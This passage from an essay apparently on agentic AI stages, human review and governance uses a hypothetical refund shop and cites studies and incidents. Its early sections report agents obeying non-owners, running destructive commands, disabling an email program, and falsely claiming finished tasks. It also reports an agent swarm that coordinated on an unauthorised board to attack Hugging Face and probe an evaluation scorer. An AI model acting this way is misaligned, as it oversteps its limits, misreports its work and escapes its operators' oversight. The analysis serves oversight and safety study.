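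In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied live agents instead. They ran six on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents, with Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 as the models. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine, a persistent memory, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. It could run commands on its machine and edit any of its instruction files. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

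The study documents eleven cases of failure. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information or ran destructive commands, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In one dispute over keeping a secret, an agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program entirely, without any reliable check that the information was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the files or settings showed they hadn't.

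Communication between agents sometimes helped. In one failed attack, agents coordinated over suspicious requests to browse their configuration files. Links that spread unsafe practices can therefore also carry warnings, and cutting them all would stop the warnings too.

Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, and a single example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. Their eleven cases were chosen from two weeks of deliberate attacks, so they cannot be used to estimate how often an ordinary user would encounter such a weakness. Many of the cases also involve one agent and one person, so they would belong at stage three even though the laboratory contained several agents.

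The agents persisted and had different owners, but people initiated most of their actions. The agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act alone. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, a feature called a heartbeat, and can also run tasks at set times. An agent could use either feature to pursue a goal for days, but both were buggy, and scheduled tasks often failed to run.

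### Moltbook and human prompting

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where only agents could post, most of them running on OpenClaw. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion based on crustaceans, written manifestos against humanity and begun to invent a private language. Many commentators took this as evidence of what agents do when people leave them alone.

People influenced what the agents on Moltbook posted. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites an investigation that found anyone could post as any agent through the site's exposed database. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, an average of about 88 each. If a thousand agents agreed on Moltbook, a dozen people could therefore have set them up to agree.

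Li tried to separate the agents' own activity from human prompting by looking at when they posted. An agent that follows its heartbeat, typically every four hours or more on Moltbook, should post at regular intervals. A person who tells it to post can do so at any moment. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

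Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a CoV of 1.3. Li classified agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a CoV above 1.0 as influenced by people.

Over two weeks, 9,838 agents posted at least five times, which was enough to classify them. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% counted as human-influenced, and the other 29.9% fell in between. Li also traced six phenomena that spread widely outside the site. None clearly began with an autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, the site's design prompted one, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

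A security breach that closed Moltbook for 44 hours allowed a partial check, because every owner then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected agents under close human direction to return first. Among agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The overall figure is well below the 54.8% given above, so the size of the contrast depends on which agents Li counted. The result fits the theory, but owners who watch their agents closely would reconnect them first even if they never told the agents what to post.

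Timing is an imperfect guide in other ways. The shutdown and the scheduling bugs that Shapira and colleagues saw in OpenClaw could both make an unprompted agent look irregular. An agent that posted every four hours for the whole fortnight, apart from one 48-hour gap, would have a CoV of 1.1 and count as human-influenced unless the calculation left that gap out. Regular timing can also hide human influence, since someone can schedule advertisements at perfectly regular intervals. Li found no significant link between timing and promotional or similar content, so the content doesn't confirm the classification.

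An agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals may still be following a person's wishes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the configuration files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and it compares the result to a programmable persona. A person who writes "you believe that agents deserve their own religion" in such a file doesn't have to prompt the agent afterwards to influence what it posts. The person has less influence if the agent can rewrite those files, as the laboratory agents could.

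The 15.3% figure therefore roughly estimates the share of active agents that posted on a schedule, not the share that had goals of their own. The evidence against the most dramatic stories is stronger because it also includes the open database and the accounts behind particular posts.

The agents' interactions were mostly shallow. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of continuing a conversation, and that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through the feed of new posts. The site's ranking of posts probably shaped who met whom more than the agents did. At one point four accounts produced about 32% of all comments, and their share of activity fell to 0.5% after the site intervened. Moltbook's operator had real power over the network, though it used little of it at first.

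### The Hugging Face incident

People built Moltbook as a network for agents and then did much of the prompting themselves. In July 2026, by contrast, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart formed their own network.

The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Between 11 and 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents was probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to the technical report it published in August.

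METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, investigated separately and also reported in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

According to METR, the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not at stealing the answers. This apparent motive came from the test itself and doesn't imply hostility towards Hugging Face. The motive is less certain than the number of messages, because investigators have to infer it from what the agents wrote and did, and an agent's written reasoning may not match what produced its behaviour.

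The incident is hard to place in the five stages. OpenAI had set up what should have been many separate single agents, which is stage three. Once the agents could read one another's messages, each one's behaviour could depend on hundreds of others, and no one had planned any roles or hand-offs. The agents had chosen their own interactions, which is one of the marks of stage five. It is less clear whether they persisted, since an agent in an evaluation normally exists only for its test. But the board kept a shared record, and a group can use such a record to build on earlier work even if its members come and go. Applying the persistence criterion strictly, and only to each agent, could miss this.

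The attack also fits poorly into the governance tiers. OpenAI ran every agent, so this was nominally singular governance, where the operator can see and stop everything. OpenAI had the authority to stop its agents, but it didn't identify them until a week after the attack ended. The closest failure in Hammond and colleagues' terms is collusion, because the agents cooperated where their operator wanted them to work alone.

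The 700 agents are 58% of the total. The spread equation gives the same share for k = 5 and q = 0.3, but the match is a coincidence, because the equation assumes that each agent reaches a few random others, whereas a message on a shared board can reach everyone. The agents also faced the same evaluation, so many could have started looking for the scorer without being prompted by messages on the board.

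For the same reason, we can't tell from the incident how much the network added. Perhaps 700 isolated agents would have tried the same thing and failed separately, or only a handful would have tried. OpenAI could find out by rerunning the evaluation in a sealed copy of the environment, once with a shared board and once with agents that really were isolated, and comparing how many attacked.

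## What people can check at each stage

OpenAI's staff had the power to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but they found out too late. What people can look at changes from stage to stage, and this affects how hard it is to notice a problem, understand it and act in time.

### From a score to a population

The table follows an employee who reviews refund claims at the online shop.

| What she reviews | What she must know | How long she has | Whether the shop can undo a mistake |
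|---|---|---|---|
| A fraud score | How often flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent | Until the shop answers the customer, perhaps days | Usually, by reopening the claim |
| A drafted reply | The order and the refund policy | Until she sends it | Easily before sending; afterwards the shop may have to keep a false promise |
| A proposed refund | The order, the payee and what the payment tool will do | As long as the agent waits for approval | Often not, once the money has gone |
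| A chain of hand-offs | What each agent received, changed and passed on | Seconds between steps, unless the pipeline pauses for her | Only by reversing the later steps too |
| The behaviour of many agents | What normal activity looks like, including that of other companies' agents | No natural pause, and a fault may show only after it has spread | Partly, since the shop controls only its own agents and records |

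A person can judge a draft by comparing its text with the order. A proposed action is harder to judge because its effects occur elsewhere. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out that a coding agent can delete data or expose a password while it works, without leaving any trace in the finished code. A programmer who reads every line of a new checkout page could still miss this.

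When several agents share files and memories, people may have to correct the shared files and the agents' notes as well as the original mistake. In mid-2025, an agent in the AI Village, Sage's long-running experiment, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the rest treated the file as proof that the list existed. Reid and colleagues report that four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

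### The reviewer's load

If the shop grew to run 50 agents, each taking 20 consequential actions an hour, such as paying refunds and changing orders, there would be 1,000 actions to check every hour. At two minutes each, checking them would take more than 33 hours of work, so the shop would need 34 people working without breaks. If the agents ran day and night and staff worked eight-hour shifts, it would need about 100 people a day.

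A reviewer can compare a refund with an order in two minutes, but probably can't trace a wrong figure back through four agents in that time. If each action took ten minutes to check, the shop would need 167 people checking at a time.

Software could instead flag the riskiest actions for review, or limits set in advance could block some actions automatically. To compare the options using invented figures, suppose 10 of the 1,000 actions are harmful. The software flags 50 actions, including 8 of the harmful ones, and reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful actions they see. The limits block 6 of the 10.

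| Approach | Reviewers needed | Harmful actions stopped, out of 10 | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything for two minutes | 34 | 9 | Harm that reviewers overlook |
| Review the 50 flagged actions for ten minutes | 9 | 7.2 | Mostly harm that the software doesn't flag |
| Set limits in advance | None | 6 | Harm within the limits |
| Set limits and review flagged actions | Up to 9 | 8.9 | Harm that passes both checks |

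The combination stops nearly as much harm as reviewing everything, with about a quarter of the staff. The 8.9 figure is too high if both checks tend to miss the same actions, which seems likely. For example, a £40 refund on the wrong order is within the payment limit and has no unusual features for the software to flag.

Limits can block legitimate requests. A rule that refunds may only go to the card that paid for the order will block a refund to an honest customer whose card has expired, and a person then has to handle the case. People also write rules that allow too much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that nearly half the active users of its coding agent's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, such as Python, which lets the agent do almost anything.

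If the queue still grows faster than people can clear it, Reid and colleagues recommend slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. They advise companies to set a maximum load for each reviewer beforehand. Nine people who spend ten minutes on each action can review 54 an hour, so the shop would have little spare capacity if the software flagged more actions than usual.

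### How people approve actions

The 90% in the table is a high estimate. Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At two minutes per check, each of the shop's reviewers would reach 50 checks in under two hours.

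Anthropic's "auto mode", in which a classifier instead of a person checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode allowed, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. If the testers and the classifier had missed commands independently, the testers would have stopped about 16. People may therefore be a weak backup for the classifier, since the commands it misses can also be hard for people to spot.

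Anthropic sells the product and used this study to justify a change to it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose company's data is at stake. The published figures also omit how often auto mode blocked harmless commands during the experiment, which matters because a checker that blocked everything would score 100%. The drop in attention over a session is more useful to the shop than the exact comparison, because its reviewers would face the same kind of repetition.

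In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Careful reviewers could also approve most prompts, because most are probably safe. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. They may pay more attention to plans because plans come up less often and they have their own opinions about how to do the job.

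People can also over-trust advice that they have time to consider. Toronto's officials never overruled their beach model. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to think it was secure.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands, without looking closely. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, which was not a significant difference. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely (70% against 43%), even after accounting for how often and how long they had used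 agents. Warning staff about the dangers therefore may not make them check more carefully.

The answers are self-reported and come from volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Respondents who inspected "diffs", which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve several of the most sensitive actions without checking them. A reviewer at the shop might likewise do better if each request showed the order, the old balance and the new one side by side.

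Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

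Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. But watching for poor work is different from watching for danger. The most common reasons for interrupting were to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Stepping in also comes too late if the agent has already taken an irreversible action.

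People were less involved in more complex tasks. In a separate sample of agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. The company estimated these shares with its own model, which sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

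### Four governance practices

Approving actions is only part of supervising agents. Reid and colleagues examine how attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation become harder when several agents work together, even if one organisation controls them all.

Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agents that caused it and the people on whose behalf they acted. After a wrong refund, an employee might find that the intake agent copied the wrong order number, the checking agent accepted it and the paying agent followed its instructions. She can find this out only if the shop recorded every message and action. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did. If all the agents share one login, she may not be able to tell which one acted. Even with a complete record, she won't be able to identify a culprit when the harm came from several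 steps that were each reasonable.

Authorisation means making sure each agent acts with permission from someone entitled to give it. The shop split its refund job so that the agent that reads complaints can't pay anyone. The split is useless if that agent can ask the paying agent for a refund and the paying agent treats the request as already approved. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. To prevent it, the paying agent's software should check for approval before every payment, even if the request is marked as approved. Authorisation also matters when an employee shuts down an orchestrator, because its helper agents may continue unless the shutdown reaches them too or their permissions expire.

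Agents' actions are hard to oversee because there are so many of them and the explanations are scattered across many agents' records. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known mistakes in the review queue to measure how many people catch. If the shop plants 20 wrong refunds and its staff catch 12, they are probably missing about 40% of similar real ones. The shop can also time reviewers as they reconstruct how a finished case reached its outcome. People who approve actions need the power to pause the system and reverse its work, and they should keep deciding some cases themselves so they don't lose the skill.

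Evaluation means checking whether a system is fit for its purpose, before launch and while it runs. Testing agents separately would have missed the conflict in which a stock agent split its orders into lots of $9,999, because each agent was doing its own job. Reid and colleagues recommend running the whole system in a closed environment for many rounds, starting with few agents and limited powers. Testers can then remove an agent, delay a reply or corrupt a message to see whether the other agents contain the fault or spread it.

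All four become harder when an outside company's agent is involved, because the shop can't read that agent's records, change its permissions or test it.

### Keeping review workable

Blackman claims that human review fails at the later stages, and the evidence supports him if review means a person approves every action. The shop can't afford the 34 reviewers it would need for every 50 agents, and many of those reviewers would stop paying attention. But companies can design systems that need fewer approvals by narrowing what agents do, limiting what they can access and making their actions reversible.

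Reid and colleagues learned about some narrow customer-facing agents that answered questions by following a handbook of standard procedures and refused when they couldn't find a relevant source. A reviewer can check such an answer against the relevant handbook page, which is much easier than judging whether an open-ended plan was sensible.

"Least privilege" is the rule that an agent gets only the permissions its job requires. An agent that can only look up orders cannot make payments, so nobody has to review it for them.

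Reviewers have more time to catch errors when an action can be reversed. Suppose the shop held every refund for a day before releasing the money. With 1,000 refunds an hour, 24,000 would be waiting at any time. An employee could check 300 of them at random in ten hours. If 1% of refunds were wrong, she would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the shop could then look for others and cancel them before paying. If only one in 1,000 were wrong, her chance would be 26%. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a fault that affects many refunds, but it is unlikely to protect a customer from an isolated error.

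Irreversible actions may be few enough for people to check individually. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, eight of the shop's 1,000 actions would be irreversible, and two people could spend ten minutes on each. But the sample covered all tool calls, including minor ones, so the share among payments and other consequential actions is probably much higher.

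Developers seem to want these protections too. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, and in more than half of the responses, they asked for agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

These designs only partly answer Blackman, because they work largely by removing freedoms that define the later stages, such as agents' ability to choose whom they deal with. A pipeline with fixed roles, small payment limits and a one-day delay can remain reviewable however many refunds it handles. If the same agents may bargain with outside parties and settle immediately, there is no delay and the reviewer has only one side's records. Blackman's claim therefore seems right for agents that act freely across companies, but too strong for a well-restricted pipeline.

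### What rules attach to

The European Union's AI Act bases many of its duties on a system's purpose. Requirements for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, include documentation, accuracy and human oversight. A bank's simple predictive model can therefore face stricter rules than a shop's refund agent, even though the agent can move money. The Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, but these cover the model, not the payment tool that a shop later connects to it.

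The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

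The European Commission counts a typical agent as an AI system under the EU AI Act, so an agent that decides who gets a loan has a high-risk use, just as a credit score does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) says the Act's scope fails to consider agents because it came out before they were common, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) similarly says the major regulations predate them. Both papers are right about the timing, and the Act has no category based on what makes agents different, such as permission to spend money or start other agents.

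American banks face a clearer gap. Liu and colleagues report that the Federal Reserve's guidance on managing model risk explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank can therefore have detailed instructions from the Federal Reserve for its credit-scoring model but none for the agent that uses the score.

Several documents published in 2026 deal specifically with agents, and following them is voluntary. Singapore published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Australia's signals intelligence agency and its partners in the Five Eyes alliance published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a top-ten list for agentic applications. Reid and colleagues recommend all three. They cite the Singapore framework for the advice to give agents their own identities in a company's access system instead of letting them use employees'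 logins, and the OWASP list for the advice to check permission at every privileged action. These rules govern an agent's identity and powers, whatever the company uses it for.

Liu and colleagues score each deployment from 1 to 3 on twelve properties, including autonomy, authority, reversibility and the number of people it could harm. A single 3 puts the system in the high-risk tier. Averaging the scores could hide a dangerous permission, because an agent with eleven 1s and one 3 would average only 1.17. However, a group of agents takes the tier of its riskiest member, so low-risk agents working in a fixed sequence could stay in the lowest tier. This conflicts with the finding that agents can pass their tests individually and still fail together.

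### What developers disclose

A shop that buys an agent needs to know how the developer tested it and how to stop it. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for such information on 30 prominent general-purpose agents as of the end of 2025. Developers disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and the researchers found no information about testing by outsiders for 23. The index has entries on eight safety topics for each agent, and 135 of these 240 entries were empty.

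Most of the published safety testing covered the underlying model, although the same model carries different risks in different harnesses. Only four of the 30 agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, a document on a system's risks and tests. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents had the highest levels of autonomy, and of those 13, only these four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

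Staufer and colleagues used public documents and correspondence with developers and ran no tests, so a company with an empty entry may have tested its agent privately. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30. The shop still can't rely on tests it doesn't know about, so it could require companies to disclose them before it buys.

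Developers also gave incomplete information about controls. They documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the agents, but four that ran autonomously had no documented stop option. On some business platforms, a company could only stop all its agents at once, which might discourage an employee from acting on a suspicion about one of them. Twelve agents either offered no way to monitor usage or only notified users when they reached a limit. Browser agents were the hardest to supervise, and two of the five gave users no way to intervene during a task. Their users are close to what Feng and colleagues call observers, but without the emergency off switch that observers have.

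The shop also needs to know when it is dealing with someone else's agent. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI for 21 of the 30 agents, and six were designed to make their traffic look like it came from a person's web browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from. With most of the others, an employee reviewing a complaint might have no reliable way to tell whether a customer or her software wrote it.

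## Does risk rise with every stage?

The shop's fraud score, drafted letters, refund agent and pipeline can all go wrong, but knowing how each one fails doesn't put them in order of risk. The claim that risk rises with every stage usually rests on an argument like this:

1. Each stage adds autonomy, coordination or unpredictability.
2. Each of these makes harm more likely or more severe, other things being equal.
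3. Safeguards and limits on use do not make up the difference.
4. Therefore, risk rises with every stage.

The argument has a gap even if all three premises are true, because a step can add one property and remove another. Suppose the shop replaces a refund agent that plans its own work with three agents that follow a fixed order. The pipeline has more coordination but less autonomy. Because other things are no longer equal, the premises don't settle whether the shop is better or worse off. A defender of the argument has to show that each step adds more danger than it removes.

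### The case for rising risk

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) explains well why the added properties are dangerous. It identifies four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination, but doesn't draw a line between agents and other systems. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Mark | Meaning | How it could do harm at the shop |
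|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | People set the goal but not the method | An agent told to reduce complaints makes the complaint form harder to find |
| Directness of impact | The system acts without a person in between | A wrong refund goes out before anyone reads it |
| Goal-directedness | The system acts as if it pursues a measurable target | An agent scored on closed cases closes them unsolved |
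| Long-term planning | Decisions depend on one another over time | A strange discount makes sense only as part of a three-month plan that nobody has seen |

The third example is reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend. Chan and colleagues describe a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing video game. It left the course and kept circling to collect points, without finishing the race.

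They also explain why such systems tend to gain authority. A more agentic system is cheaper to run because it needs less human work, and it can search a wider range of solutions than people would think of. Companies therefore have reason to give it more important jobs. Critics often object that the harm comes from a system's authority, not its type. That objection is weaker if people give a system more authority because it is more agentic.

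The evidence for the worst outcomes was thin in 2023. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment by Perez and colleagues in which more reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) made a language model more likely to express goals such as gaining wealth or avoiding shutdown. They warn that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it. They also call for ways to measure agency so that researchers can study when it causes harm and when it merely accompanies it. This suggests they had argued for a link between agency and harm but had not yet measured it.

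Mitchell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and identified 14 values that agents might serve or damage. They then considered what happens to each value as the model gains more control over a program's flow, and found three patterns.

An inherent risk comes from the model itself and is present at every level. For example, a language model can misstate a price whether or not it has tools. An amplified risk grows with autonomy. The same misstated price can lead an agent to choose the wrong tool and then take several more wrong steps. In a countervailing relationship, autonomy brings both new risks and new benefits. As an agent does more of the work, it saves its user more time if it is accurate but leaves more errors to find and fix if it is not.

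Mitchell and colleagues mark nine of the 14 values as amplified: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. The other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability) are countervailing. Seven of the 14 also carry an inherent risk. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and that systems which leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and harms.

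The count of nine to five doesn't measure how much risk rises, since one safety failure may matter more or less than all the gains in efficiency. Some of the markings are also debatable. Humanlikeness is marked as amplified, but the only explanation given is that its risks are present at every level. Safety is also marked as amplified, although Mitchell and colleagues mention robots that could defuse bombs in place of people. Such robots would make the people they replace safer, which a benefit like a faster refund doesn't do.

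Both papers give much stronger support for a rise in risk from a generative model to a single agent than for a rise at the later steps. The four marks and the levels of program flow describe how freely a system works without people, and splitting the shop's one agent into three does not by itself make the system rate higher on either scale.

### Coordination without language models

Almost by definition, each stage adds something. But older trading and pricing programs show that earlier kinds of system can already have properties that the ordering places in later stages.

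In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US financial markets fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by two US regulators. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

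This rule could create a feedback loop. Suppose, with invented figures, that traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, so the program tried to sell 1,800 in the next. If fast-trading programs then doubled the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the first program would try to sell 3,600, even though there were no new buyers. High-frequency traders did pass contracts back and forth in a similar way. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they exchanged over 27,000 contracts in about 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings.

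Buyers almost disappeared. The fall spread to other markets as traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes before. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at one of the regulators, said there was no single culprit and also mentioned bad economic news from Europe that day (Chilton, 2010, *Crash Cart*).

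Kirilenko and colleagues examined every account's trades and found that the high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. These traders and the other short-term intermediaries never held more than a combined 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 on sale. The owner of any one high-frequency trading program would therefore have learned little about the crash by testing it on an ordinary day.

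Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied a slower danger by simulating competing sellers. Each seller's program used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It kept a table with an estimate, Q, of the long-run profit from charging each of 15 prices after each combination of prices that the two sellers had charged last time. With two sellers, the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updated one entry:

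new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best next Q)

The learning rate, α, sets how much weight the latest result gets. The discount factor, δ, sets how much future profit counts, and "best next Q" is the highest estimate for the situation the program now faces. Suppose the old estimate is £100, the program earns £6, and the best next Q is £110. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new estimate is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (6 + 104.50), or about £101.60. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but at first it often tries prices at random.

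Calvano and colleagues measured the result on a scale from 0, the profit under ordinary competition, to 1, the profit if the sellers acted as a single monopoly:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Average gains ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, depending on how the programs learned and experimented. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices. When a seller cut its price, they learned to punish it by charging less for a while, then gradually returned to the higher price. Collusion weakened as sellers were added but remained substantial with three or four.

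High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly. To check this, Calvano and colleagues reduced the weight the programs gave to future profits, so that later punishment would matter less. When this weight, δ, fell to 0.35, the gain dropped from over 0.8 to 0.16. The gain was also small when the programs had no memory of past prices. The high prices therefore seem to depend on the threat of punishment.

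The main weakness of the result is how long the programs took to settle. At the midpoint of the settings, they needed 850,000 rounds on average, which would be about 97 years if shops changed their prices hourly, or a year and seven months if they changed them every minute. But prices began to rise much earlier, and evidence from the German petrol stations suggests that something similar can happen in real markets.

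A program that picks one of 15 prices from a table is much closer to a predictive model than to a language model. But two such programs owned by different companies can form a system typical of stage five, as the textbook sellers' programs on Amazon did.

Recommendation systems are another exception to the order. Chan and colleagues report that YouTube, Meta and Spotify have used reinforcement learning to choose what to show people, and that systems trained for long-term engagement have an incentive to change their users' preferences. A recommendation system belongs at stage one because it picks from a fixed list, but it acts directly, pursues a target and makes decisions that depend on one another. It therefore has more of the four marks than a chatbot that only drafts letters.

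These cases are evidence against using stage to rank the risks of any two systems. They don't show whether a more advanced design would be riskier in the same job, for instance if the petrol stations replaced their pricing programs with language-model agents.

### Checkers and better models

Adding coordination between agents can lower risk. Suppose the shop's refund agent pays 10,000 claims a year and gets 100 of them wrong, losing £40 each time. The shop adds a second agent that can only block payments. It stops 70 of the wrong payments but also delays 200 correct ones, each costing £5 in annoyance and staff time. The shop avoids £2,800 of losses at a cost of £1,000.

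The result depends on what the checker is allowed to do. A checker that can only block refunds can annoy customers but can't send money to the wrong person, while one that can also change the amount can introduce errors of its own. The checker would be less useful if it shared faults with the system it checks, as happens when similar models vote, or if a manager stopped sampling refunds because the checker was there.

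More autonomy doesn't always make harm more likely either. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than professional testers did. Replacing the testers with the classifier would have made the coding agent more autonomous and, on that measure, safer. Chan and colleagues give the older example of factory robots, which work for long periods without an operator but affect little beyond the product they make.

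Unpredictability is more plausibly harmful in itself, because the shop can't prepare for a failure it hasn't foreseen. But the danger depends on what varies, and unexpected wording matters less than an invented refund policy.

Risk can also vary widely between models at the same stage. In the *Boiling the Frog* tests of office agents, the worst model carried out risky requests more than four times as often as the best. With differences this large, a well-chosen agent may be safer than a badly chosen system at an earlier stage, unless moving to the later stage multiplies the risk by even more.

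A newer model isn't necessarily safer. In the UK simulation of supply-chain attacks, the newest of three models completed the most attacks. Chan and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues in which reward hacking rose abruptly in models that were larger or trained for longer, because those models were better at finding unintended ways to score.

A defender of the argument can fairly reply that the premise includes the condition "other things being equal", which excludes a change of model. But this reply weakens the conclusion, because the argument then applies only when the same model does the same job under the same limits. Few companies keep all three the same when they move from one design to another.

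### Limits and the pressure to relax them

Companies can offset added danger by narrowing what an agent does, as with the customer-service agents that answer only from a handbook. Markets can have safeguards too. During the Flash Crash, the exchange automatically paused trading in the S&P 500 futures for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and then began to recover. Some shares and funds kept falling after that, but the pause was a small intervention for what it may have achieved. It was possible because one exchange controlled all trading in that contract, whereas agents that meet on the open internet have no equivalent central control.

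Companies may also loosen limits on agents over time. Mitchell and colleagues reported in early 2025 that technology companies had held back agents that could make purchases on their own, because an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. By January 2026, companies had relaxed that limit for some Mastercard purchases in Australia, with a safeguard that identifies the agent to merchants and banks. This is only one example, so it can't show whether safeguards are usually adequate when limits are loosened.

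Chan and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards more agentic systems. A company that automates more can charge less, and its rivals have to follow or lose customers. Armies face a similar pressure if an opponent's systems can act faster than people can decide. Researchers and companies also gain prestige from building more capable agents.

The pressure is most harmful when others bear the cost of mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop could save £20,000 a year by letting its agent settle larger claims without review. The expected harm is £30,000, of which the shop would pay £8,000 and its customers and suppliers £22,000. The shop would gain £12,000, but the combined result for everyone would be a £10,000 loss. If the law made the shop pay for all the harm, the shop would lose £10,000 by relaxing the limit, so it would have a good reason to keep the limit.

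Chan and colleagues consider the objection that unreliability will deter companies from deploying these systems. They accept that failures are a barrier but think it is weak compared with the hype and the money invested, especially since the people who suffer from failures often don't decide whether to deploy the system. Their argument seems more convincing for welfare applicants, who can't choose another government office, than for the shop's customers, who can buy their kettles elsewhere.

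They don't think the outcome is inevitable, and suggest that governments could keep systems above a certain level of agency out of fields such as energy, finance and health care. The claim that safeguards won't offset the added risk is therefore a forecast of what companies and governments will do, and it may hold in some industries but not others.

### An expected-loss comparison

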